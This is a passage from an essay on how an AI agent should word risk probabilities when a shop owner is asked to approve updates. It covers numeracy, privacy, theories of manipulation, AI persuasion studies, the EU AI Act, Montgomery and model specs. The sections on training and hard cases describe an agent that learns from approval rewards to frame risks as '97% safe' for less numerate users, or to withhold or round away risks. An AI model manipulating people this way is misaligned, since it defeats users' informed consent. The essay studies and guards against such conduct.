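Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar gap without using biographies. They rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency, producing 190,911 versions, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models' vocabulary and style followed the user's, though they did not copy spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse responses. Some of this may be peculiar to writing tasks, where a model may reasonably try to match the user's style. But most adults with low numeracy also have low literacy, so the people who most need a clear explanation of risk may get a worse one because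 of how they write.

These findings favour presenting numbers in the same layout however the owner writes. They also suggest that an agent that does store a judgment of the owner's numeracy should use it only to choose the layout. If the notes that the model reads before every task include "poor with numbers", that judgment could also affect which options the agent mentions, how much detail it gives and whether it asks the owner at all.

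### Stereotyping, privacy and dignity

Critics of adapting worry about stereotyping even when the answers are accurate. Education is the easiest label to use, and *ELI-Why* (2025) describes how to prompt models to write explanations for readers with different levels of schooling. That may be sensible for science lessons, but a degree is a poor guide to numeracy. Dialect or traces of another language in someone's writing are even worse guides. The errors would also fall unevenly. An immigrant accountant who writes clumsy English would keep getting the simple version, while a fluent writer who can't compare 1 in 33 with 1 in 100 would never get it.

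Someone who defends adapting risk information can reply that the AI should judge the individual rather than the group. This reply is good if the AI relies on the person's answers to questions about risk, but weak if it infers their numeracy from their writing. The AI learned how writing relates to numeracy from other people, so this inference works the way a stereotype does.

The privacy objection is strongest when an agent infers numeracy without telling the person. Park and colleagues acknowledge that typing patterns can help to identify someone, and that a motor impairment or an unfamiliar keyboard can distort the result. A numeracy label is also sensitive, because a lender selling expensive loans could use it to find shop owners who have trouble with percentages. A shop owner gives her agent messages, orders and accounts for a purpose but hasn't disclosed her numeracy, so guessing it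 can intrude on her privacy even if the guess adds little to what the agent already sees. Keeping the guess on her own device and deleting it after use would reduce the danger, but telling her about it would be better, because she could then correct it. If the agent would be reluctant to show her the label, it probably shouldn't keep one, whatever the law requires.

Adapting to a person's numeracy can also offend their dignity. Most adults would be annoyed to learn that their own software had labelled them bad at maths and simplified things for them, and by the earlier calculation the label could be wrong for half of the people given it. A test is more open, but it reverses the relationship by making the owner sit an exam for an agent that is supposed to work for them.

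A reasonable reply to this objection is that withholding help for fear of giving offence isn't respectful either. An owner who loses a day's orders because she misread a percentage has more reason to be angry than one who found the explanation a little too simple. Giving everyone the line with the subtraction already done meets both concerns, because nobody is singled out to receive it.

Asking clarifying questions can also be unfair. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts needless requests for clarification as "soft refusals" because they deny people the service they wanted and give them extra work. If an agent asked extra questions only of people who wrote in a certain way, those people would consistently get slower service, even if each question was polite.

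### Four policies for one shop owner

The policies differ in what the agent learns and in what the owner pays for it:

| Policy | What the agent learns | Cost to the owner | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default | Nothing about her | Reading a short table | She misreads it and the agent never finds out |
| Asking | Her taste, her confidence or her reasons, depending on the question | A few seconds each time | The wrong question misleads the agent, or the questions become a nuisance |
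| Short test | A rough numeracy score | About three minutes, once | The score is wrong, or she resents the test |
| Silent inference | A guess of unknown accuracy | Some of her privacy | The guess is wrong and she can't correct it |

**One default** means using the request with the table and the two grids. It works before the agent knows anything about her, and her writing style can't change it. Its weakness is that the agent can't tell from a yes whether she has understood.

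**A short numeracy test** would take longer than reading the request and change very little, because the default already suits someone with a low score. If she scored well, the agent might leave out the grids and save her a few seconds. But if her score was lucky and the agent left out the subtraction too, she could end up understanding the risk less well. A test might be worthwhile for someone who approves hundreds of complicated risks a year, but only if the agent could use the score to choose a format that helped.

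An agent that silently infers the owner's numeracy could guess too low or too high. She might type short, misspelled messages on her phone between customers but work out margins and discounts in her head all day. An agent that judged her by the messages would talk down to her. Or she might write long, confident emails but be bad with percentages. Overestimating her is more dangerous, because the agent would remove the help she needed and then treat her approval as well informed. In either case she would have no chance to object, and the secrecy would make it easier for the agent to steer her.

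How much an agent learns by asking depends heavily on the question. "Are you good with numbers?" mostly measures confidence, and "Would you like a table or a picture?" measures taste. It is more useful to ask "What made you pick that one?" after she has chosen. If she replies that she can't close on a Saturday, she has weighed the closure. If she replies that 1 in 100 sounded worse than 3 in 100, the agent has found a misunderstanding that no general numeracy score would have revealed, and it can explain the risk again before acting. Cao and Huang's results give some reason to think that a language model can learn from such answers, though their participants were playing a part and the questions were not about probabilities.

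Experiments so far have found only small gains from adapting, and it would take a large gain to justify a test or a secret guess. The agent should therefore start with the default for everyone. It should ask for the owner's reasons only when a mistake would have serious consequences and the choice is close, as it is here, because she would soon answer without thinking if it asked with every monthly update. The owner can also ask for a different format. If she says she prefers percentages, for example, the agent should use them from then on, display the setting where she can find it, and keep the line that shows the subtraction.

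## When adapting the presentation becomes manipulation

An agent that learns which formats the shop owner understands can use that knowledge to explain risks to her better, or to get its way. Suppose that after a year of requests, the agent has noticed that she reads the table correctly but takes "97% safe" to mean there is nothing to worry about. It could then show her the table so that she understands the risk, or write "97% safe" just to get her approval.

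Knowledge that helps an agent explain a probability is hard to separate from knowledge that helps it manipulate. An agent that knows the owner doesn't turn 97% into 3% unprompted can do the subtraction for her, or it can show her only the figure that suits its purpose. A numeracy score wouldn't help it much in steering her, since such a score is a poor guide to how one person will respond. A record of her past answers could be much more useful, and an agent with a long memory will have one.

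### Understanding and approval as aims

An agent could choose the format that the most people understand or the format that the most people approve. Suppose that it asks 100 owners to approve the quick update. If they all understood the risk, 50 would approve and 50 would insist on the slow update. Suppose also that everyone who misreads the request approves it, because the quick update then seems to have no drawback, and that misreading is equally common in both halves. These figures are invented:

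| | Default table | "97% safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the risk | 80 | 50 |
| Understand it and approve | 40 | 25 |
| Misread it and approve | 20 | 50 |
| Total approvals | 60 | 75 |
| Approvals from owners who would have refused if they had understood | 10 | 25 |

Owners understand the risk best from the default table, but more of them approve the quick update when it is described as "97% safe". The 50 owners who really want the update approve it either way. The 15 extra approvals all come from owners who would have refused if they had understood the risk.

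Helping people understand a request also helps get it approved when misreading it would make them too fearful. If everyone who misread the request refused it, the default table would get 40 approvals and "97% safe" only 25, so the clearest format would also get the most approvals. The two aims conflict when understanding a request would lead some people to refuse it, and asking matters most for those requests.

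### How training could favour approval

An agent could come to prefer approval without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models partly on how people react to their answers. A developer might count an approved request as a success, since a refusal often leaves the task unfinished. Training could then work like this:

1. The agent words similar requests in slightly different ways.
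2. Users approve some of them and refuse others.
3. Training makes the wordings that came before approvals more likely, especially with similar users.

With the invented approval rates of 60% and 75%, about 200 requests in each wording would be enough to reveal the difference, which would be more than three times its standard error of 4.6 points. If the difference came mostly from less numerate owners, and their messages differed in some way from other people's, training could link the wording to that kind of message. The agent would then say "97% safe" mainly to the people swayed by that wording, even though nobody had written such a rule or given the agent a numeracy score.

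Asking owners a month later whether they were satisfied would hardly correct this, because satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people understood a rare risk. Most of those who misread it never find out. After one quick update, 97 of 100 owners have lost nothing and kept the shop open, so nearly all of them are pleased, including those who would have refused. Even after twelve monthly updates, about 69% have lost nothing.

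This argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment. In *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, on a Cardiff University blog, the philosopher Michael Klenk raises a related concern that generative AI increases the risk of manipulating people unwittingly, even when its users mean no harm.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what manipulation is, and their accounts lead to different judgments about an agent's choice of format. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence on another person's decision. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulator hides the influence, usually by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. Susser and colleagues count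 framing effects among these weaknesses, so on their account it is possible to manipulate someone using only true statements. They think manipulation is more worrying when it targets a particular person's weaknesses.

People rarely know exactly why a message affects them, so this account needs a limit on what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can easily guess that health officials want to put them off smoking, so the influence is open. It would be hidden if alcohol companies had secretly paid for the warnings to drive smokers to drink. Similarly, an owner who sees a grid of squares will assume that the agent wants her to understand the risk. The agent manipulates her if it chose the grid to make her more likely to agree.

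Robert Noggle, in a 1996 theory that Susser and colleagues summarize, instead describes manipulation as an attempt to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things the person has reason to want, and emotions fit the situation. An agent that deliberately left the owner thinking the two updates were equally safe would be manipulating her, even if every figure it gave was correct.

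These two accounts disagree about whether secret influence that improves a decision is manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who plans an evening of drinking, agrees that it's a bad idea and worries about gaining weight. Friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends hid their plan. On Noggle's account it doesn't seem to be, since the person ended up with true beliefs and a better decision. The same dispute would arise if an agent quietly showed the owner true stories about shops that had lost orders.

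Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The agent can do the subtraction for the owner and still meet this standard, because the part that needs her judgment is weighing lost orders against hours of closure. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" hides a moral question about how much reflection people are owed. When the agent asks for her approval, a reasonable answer is that she needs to understand enough for her own priorities to determine her decision.

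Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She can see what he is doing, but it still seems manipulative. Susser and colleagues would reply that an open guilt trip is either coercion or persuasion by a bad reason. Klenk also objects that, on their view, an attempted trick stops being manipulation if the victim sees through it, so whether someone acted manipulatively would depend on how alert the victim was.

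According to Klenk, a person acts manipulatively when they try to get someone to do something without caring whether the method reveals the other person's reasons for doing it. They don't have to be aware that they don't care. Klenk first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the earlier word made people think of lazy manipulators rather than clever ones.

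An agent trained on approvals is best described as indifferent to whether its wording explains anything. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden, and perhaps nobody did, at least until the company learned why a wording worked and kept using it. For Klenk, it is enough that the agent seeks approval and would use the wording even if it explained nothing. Whether software can seek anything is debatable, and Klenk allows that such systems might be tools of manipulation rather than manipulators. Either way, a developer can usefully ask whether training would have favoured the wording if it had won just as many approvals but left everyone confused.

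Klenk's definition is broad enough to cover many things that parents do to get small children to behave, and what designers do when they steer people toward what is good for them. Klenk accepts this, and suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible, so calling a format manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the agent shows most owners the table, but tells this owner only that the quick update is "97% safe", because she tends to agree when it phrases things that way. The figure is correct, but the agent hides its reason and exploits a weakness it knows she has. The wording also gives her little to weigh, and the agent chose it without caring whether it informed her. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the agent meant to leave her with a false belief or too little worry.

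*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a surgeon considers telling a patient that four in five people like him are free of cancer for at least five years after an operation, rather than that one in five still have it. She knows the positive version would make him more likely to consent, and she would tell him about the operation's drawbacks either way. If the operation is clearly the best thing for him, the positive wording seems kind. The shop's agent can't defend its wording this way, because it doesn't know which update is best for the owner. That depends on how much she minds losing orders, which is why it is asking her.

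The two wordings may not give the same information. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* cites evidence that survival and death rates can suggest different limits to the true figure. Someone might take "97% safe" to mean that the chance of loss is at most 3%, and "a 3% chance of loss" to mean that it is at least 3%. If the owner reads them that way, the agent has misled her about the size of the risk as well as changing the emphasis.

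Banning positive wording wouldn't solve the problem. Less numerate people in the Japanese study rated a survival rate as riskier than the matching death rate, so an agent seeking their approval would present the death rate. That choice would be wrong because the agent made it to influence their answer.

In another case, the agent **rounds a small risk of catastrophe to "very unlikely"**. Suppose a different update has a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying all the shop's customer records, and a safer version avoids this but closes the shop for four hours. The agent thinks the owner dislikes numbers, so it tries to keep things simple.

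If the records are worth $400,000 to her, a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing them costs her $200 on average. If the safer version means closing for four hours and losing $150 in trade, it is the better choice. But "very unlikely" could also describe a one-in-a-million risk, which would cost her 40 cents on average, and then closing the shop would not be worthwhile. The phrase therefore hides the size of the risk, which should decide her choice. At 1 in 2,000 per update, monthly updates over ten years would also give her about a 6% chance of losing the records.

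An agent that rounds in good faith isn't manipulating her on most of these accounts, because it has no hidden aim and isn't trying to mislead her. But her approval is as uninformed as if it had tricked her, so avoiding manipulation isn't enough. If the agent had learned to say "very unlikely" because the phrase stops people asking questions, that would be manipulation on Klenk's account as well. The agent would do better to write, "If 2,000 shops ran this update, about one would lose all its customer records for good."

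It is harder to object when the agent uses a vivid picture to steer someone toward the safer option. Suppose the agent thinks the owner underestimates how bad a lost day would be, and puts a photograph of angry customers beside the quick update. On Noggle's account, this could be acceptable if she was too relaxed and the picture brought her worry closer to a level that fits the risk. But the picture could also make her worry too much, since pictures seemed to worry the less numerate students in the Barcelona study more than text did.

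Klenk would count the photograph as manipulation if the agent chose it to change the owner's decision and didn't care whether it showed her any reasons. Parmer is more sympathetic to steering in general and argues that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but that a designer can also exploit their good reasoning to lead them where the designer wants. The owner might think sensibly about the angry customers and never consider the four hours of lost trade, because she had no picture of an empty shop.

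The photograph seems wrong here because safety is only one of the two things she has to weigh. By pushing her toward the safer option, the agent makes a decision it was supposed to ask her about. It would be different if she had asked what happened during the last outage, or if the agent illustrated both drawbacks equally vividly.

In the last case, the owner has had a bad month, so the agent **withholds the numbers to spare her anxiety** and asks her to approve the quick update without mentioning the lost orders. A kind friend might do the same, but her approval shows almost nothing about what she wants if the request leaves out the main drawback. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of a 2025 book, Sunstein includes hiding crucial information among the tricks that prevent people from deliberating.

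The agent can protect her without deceiving her. It could say that the update carries a small risk of losing a day's orders, and ask if she wants the figures now or would rather decide later. She might also have told it in advance to choose the slow update whenever she is too stressed to deal with numbers. Then she has made the decision herself, and the agent isn't using her distress to get her approval.

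### The objection that no format is neutral

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a defence of choosing a format for its influence. Every format influences people somehow, so perhaps an agent does nothing wrong by choosing the influence it prefers. For example, a doctor has to give the survival rate, the death rate or both, and a doctor who gives both has to put one first.

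Noggle replies with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, even though an agent can't avoid influencing the owner, it can still refrain from choosing a format because of the answer that format will produce.

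This reply shows what the agent shouldn't do, but not which format it should use. One way to check a format is to ask whether the agent would have chosen the same format if it had wanted the opposite answer. If it chose the table because more people understand tables, it would use the same table whichever update it preferred. The table may still make some people more likely to approve, even though the agent chose it for a neutral reason.

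An agent can also remove some of the bias from a format. The default request suggested earlier has a bias in its last line, which states that 100 slow updates would save 2 days of orders. The table gives the closure as 4 hours for each update, but nothing adds this up to 400 hours. An owner who skims to the last line sees the total benefit of the slow update without its total cost. A fairer version would be: *"If you did 100 updates, the slow one would lose 2 fewer days of orders than the quick one, but it would close the shop for 400 hours."*

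Bias can also come from what the agent includes. Noggle mentions that nutrition labels, which are accurate and useful, might lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. There would be a similar problem if the agent compared the two updates in its request but left out the option of running the slow one overnight. Nobody can list every possibility, but the agent should at least include any option it knows the owner would probably prefer.

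### Nudges and boosts

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing the financial incentives. A cafeteria nudges people when it puts fruit at eye level. An agent would nudge the owner if it ticked the box for the slow update before she opened the request.

*Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) separates nudges that only make information clearer from those that influence people in other ways, and finds many of the first kind unobjectionable. Susser and colleagues would accept any nudge that is open and doesn't exploit a weakness, and they think most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend pass this test. They are less sure about one from Minnesota, where the state told residents that 90% of people pay their taxes. The figure was true, but residents may not have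 realized it was meant to make them follow the crowd.

In 2017 Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with boosts, which aim to improve people's ability to make decisions. Teaching someone to turn percentages into natural frequencies is a boost. A nudge usually works only while it is in place, but a person can keep using a skill after the lesson ends. Boosts also need the person's cooperation, so they are hard to carry out in secret.

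The default request falls somewhere between the two. Its grids and subtraction help the owner with this decision but may not help with the next one. To boost her skill, the agent could show her once how to convert "97% safe" to 3 losses in 100, then offer to let her try the next conversion herself. If she learns to do this unprompted, the wording "97% safe" should influence her less, whoever uses it, including the agent.

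Training the owner in numeracy would take time, though, and she probably got an agent to save time. Such training also seems to work slowly, since six sessions raised scores only slightly in the experiment by Chesney and colleagues. A short lesson on one kind of request might work better, because she would need to learn only one step. It makes sense to offer her the lesson, but the agent should still give her a clear request if she declines.

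### How well AI persuades people

Experiments show that an AI trying to change people's minds can be very good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The table gives the shift that each group of humans achieved, compared with a chat about something else, and how many more points the AI achieved:

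| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

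The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell the two apart.

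This is a good reason to keep requests for approval short. An agent seeking approval could hide the 3% among thirty true statements about the benefits of updating promptly. The effect on people's opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but an agent asking for approval needs to influence the owner for only a few minutes.

Hidden persuasion over a longer period had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This changed their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations,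 or about 21 points.

The researchers conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to have such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong effects in studies haven't appeared in real life. This is less reassuring about an agent's requests, because the owner has to answer before the update can go ahead, and the agent's message may be all she reads about it. The agent also only needs to sway a decision she may never have thought about before, rather than a settled political opinion.

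The evidence is mixed on how much tailoring a message to a person increases its persuasiveness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. It also cites large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and others in which personalization had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither targeting a message nor letting people discuss it with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

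None of these studies tested whether an AI could sway people by choosing the format of a probability based on their numeracy. They mostly tailored political messages to people's views or personalities, so their small effects don't rule out a larger effect from tailoring probability formats.

Telling people about the influence may not remove it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, a short warning made people less susceptible in two studies. The results may differ because the political warning mentioned biased or selective information, while the AI in the conspiracy study relied mainly on facts that people had little reason to resist. If so, telling the owner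 "I want you to approve this" would protect her less than telling her what the wording leaves out.

An AI can manipulate people even when it is required to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that an AI was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it was told to give only accurate information. That instruction would stop an AI from inventing a lower risk, but not from saying "97% safe" only to people who won't think about the other 3%.

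## Rules and checks for adapted risk information

A rule for risk information has to cover whether people understand the information as well as whether it is accurate. No law seems to deal specifically with how an AI agent words a probability when it asks for approval. The closest existing rules are the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, the law on consent to medical treatment, and AI companies' documents on how their models should behave.

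### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Since August 2025, a company that breaks them has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

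Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. Going by the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, an AI system falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
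3. It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the shop's agent says "97% safe" only to owners who don't think about the other 3%. The second and third conditions could well be met, because some of those owners approve an update that they would have refused if they had understood the risk. An effect is enough for the second condition, but the first requires a "purposefully" manipulative technique. That is harder to judge if training favoured the wording and nobody chose it, because it isn't obvious whose purpose would count.

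The fourth condition probably excludes most requests like the shop's, since one lost day of orders is a nuisance rather than a significant harm. Losing every customer record would be significant, but at 1 in 2,000 it isn't likely for any one shop. If 100,000 shops approved the same update, about 50 would lose their records. The article also covers harm to a "group of persons", so a court might consider those 50 shops together rather than the small risk to each shop.

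Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The system need not use a manipulative technique. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation.

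Low numeracy itself is not on that list, though some people who have it would still be protected on other grounds. An agent that exploited the confusion of very old customers might break the rule. So might one that exploited dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects work with numbers, if a court treated it as a disability. A lender that used an AI to find poor borrowers who misread interest rates would also risk breaking it. But about a quarter of adults in the OECD's survey have low numeracy, and many of them are not old, disabled or poor. A healthy 40-year-old shop owner with an ordinary income who can't compare 1 in 33 with 1 in 100 would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

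The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain both bans but don't bind the courts. They exclude "lawful persuasion" from the bans, so an agent may openly recommend the slow update and give its reasons. The Act bans the worst abuses, but an agent could comply with it and still collect thousands of approvals from people who misread the request.

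### Montgomery and the particular patient

Medical law sets a higher standard. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders can't pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dr Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk. Shoulder dystocia occurred during the birth, and in the 12 minutes it took to free the baby, he was deprived of oxygen and suffered cerebral palsy.

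Mrs Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, so low numeracy wasn't the cause. She told the doctor more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she didn't ask "specifically about exact risks", and the lower courts held that a general worry didn't oblige the doctor to explain them. That rule would be especially hard on less numerate patients, who often avoid asking questions.

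Dr McLellan kept quiet because she thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small. The risk looks larger or smaller depending on which of the judgment's figures a doctor uses. Out of 10,000 diabetic mothers giving birth vaginally, about 950 would have shoulder dystocia. If 0.2% of those cases injure the nerves of the baby's arm, that is about 2 babies. Fewer than 1 baby would suffer cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord. Dr McLellan considered the last two figures, but the judges thought the 950 mattered too, because the emergency is frightening and dangerous for the mother even when the baby is unharmed.

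The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has. An agent that left out every risk below 1% would therefore fail this test.

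If the same standard applied to the shop's agent, the first half of the test would set the minimum facts it must tell every owner, and the second half would require it to adapt to each one. If the owner had once mentioned losing a big customer because of an outage, the agent should tell her when an update could cause another outage, even if other owners wouldn't care. Adapting in this way lets the agent add facts for one owner but not remove any.

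The information must also be understandable. The court said that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely asking for a signature. An owner's click on "approve" is much like that signature.

Dr McLellan also expected women who knew of the risk to ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. She offered one to women of Mrs Montgomery's height if the estimated birth weight was over 4 kilograms. She estimated that Mrs Montgomery's baby would weigh 3.9 kilograms and ignored the 10% margin of error, because counting it would have meant operating on nearly all diabetic women. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. The judges said that a doctor who prefers one treatment should explain why, after making sure the patient knows the case for and against each. They allowed doctors to withhold a risk if telling the patient would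 seriously harm her health, but not to prevent her from making a choice they disagree with. A patient may also decline to hear the risks.

*Montgomery* is a better model for an agent than the AI Act, even though it binds doctors in the United Kingdom, not software, and a lost day of orders is much less serious than a brain injury. It starts from what the person needs to know, while the Act starts from the harm that follows if she is misled.

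### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

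The rule on manipulation is older. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds these commitments unchanged. They seem aimed mainly at large-scale misuse. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version is closer to the shop's problem. In it, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and also one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model should raise things the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of her decision as one she has already made.

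The new version also gives models more room to adapt. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that models can follow the user's preferences. A new section covers memories and earlier conversations. By Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or revealing private information, and should work it in "silently or naturally" where possible. That is good advice for remembering that someone is vegetarian, but it is awkward for risk information, because an owner can't correct a choice of format that the agent never mentioned.

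Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through true statements or selective framing, such as saying "97% safe" to make the owner forget the other 3%. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting, but its values should stay the same.

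Both documents describe how models should behave rather than how they do. KIberblick points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer who wants to know whether an agent explains risks fairly therefore has to test it.

### Checks on each request

The simplest check is whether every version of a request contains the same core facts, whatever its format. For the shop, these are what can go wrong, how often it happens with each update, and how long the shop has to close. A second program could try to extract these facts from the finished message alone. If it can't, or gets a different number, the agent doesn't send the message.

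| Core fact | "The quick update is 97% safe" | "3 in 100 quick updates lose a day's orders" | Default request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Missing | Present | Present |
| Risk of the quick update | Present | Present | Present |
| Risk of the slow update | Missing | Missing | Present |
| Closure for the slow update | Missing | Missing | Present |

This check would catch omissions, but a message with the right facts in its twentieth paragraph would still pass. So the developer also needs to limit the length and specify where the core appears.

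Another safeguard is to give both frames together, as in "Out of 100 quick updates, 97 go well and 3 lose a day's orders." The owner then doesn't have to do the conversion that many people skip, and the agent can't choose the frame that suits it. The evidence is mixed. In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding and Hypothetical Treatment Choices*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) showed people graphs about a preventive operation. The graphs showed how many patients were still alive over time, how many had died, or both. People who saw both understood the figures better than those who saw only deaths, and were more willing to have the operation. But on both measures they were much like the people who saw only survival.

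Showing both frames therefore didn't bring people to a midpoint. One frame may be easier to read, and people may rely on it even when the other is beside it. Both frames are still worth giving because everyone then gets the full description, but a developer shouldn't assume that their effects cancel out.

An agent that changes the format for one person should tell her. It could add a short line under the request, such as "I'm showing counts because you asked for them in March", with a button to switch to percentages. Disclosure may not weaken the effect of the wording, but it lets her correct a wrong guess. It also forces the developer to have a reason they can show her, which would rule out "I'm showing this version because you usually say yes to it".

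None of these checks shows whether the owner has understood. Doctors and nurses sometimes test understanding with teach-back. They ask the patient to repeat the information in their own words, then explain again whatever the patient got wrong. In *Closing the Loop*, Schillinger and colleagues (2003) studied visits by 74 diabetic patients with low health literacy and found that doctors checked understanding for only 12% of the new ideas they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, though doctors who check more may also provide better treatment.

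A randomized trial gives firmer evidence of a smaller benefit. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, Fink and colleagues (2010) had some of 575 surgical patients repeat back key facts about their operation before consenting. Those patients scored 71% on a test of understanding, compared with 68% for the others. This is a modest gain for a step that takes extra time. But an agent would use teach-back partly to find out who has misunderstood, which can be useful even if average scores barely rise.

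The agent could check the owner's understanding by asking, "So that I know I explained this properly, what would you tell a business partner about the difference between these two updates?" This is a better test than "Do you understand?", which invites a yes, or a question about the figures, since an owner can copy "3 in 100" off the screen without thinking. A good answer mentions that the quick update loses orders more often and that the slow one closes the shop. The exact figures matter less, unless the choice is so close that they would change it. A separate program should judge the answer, because an agent that benefits from approval might mark too generously. The program should ignore spelling and grammar. The agent should ask this question only for serious decisions and a small random sample of the rest.

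The agent should log the exact message it showed, the core facts behind it, the reason for any adaptation and the owner's answer. Without the message, nobody can later tell whether the owner saw "3% risk" or "97% safe" when she approved. The log doesn't need a numeracy score.

### An audit of two wordings

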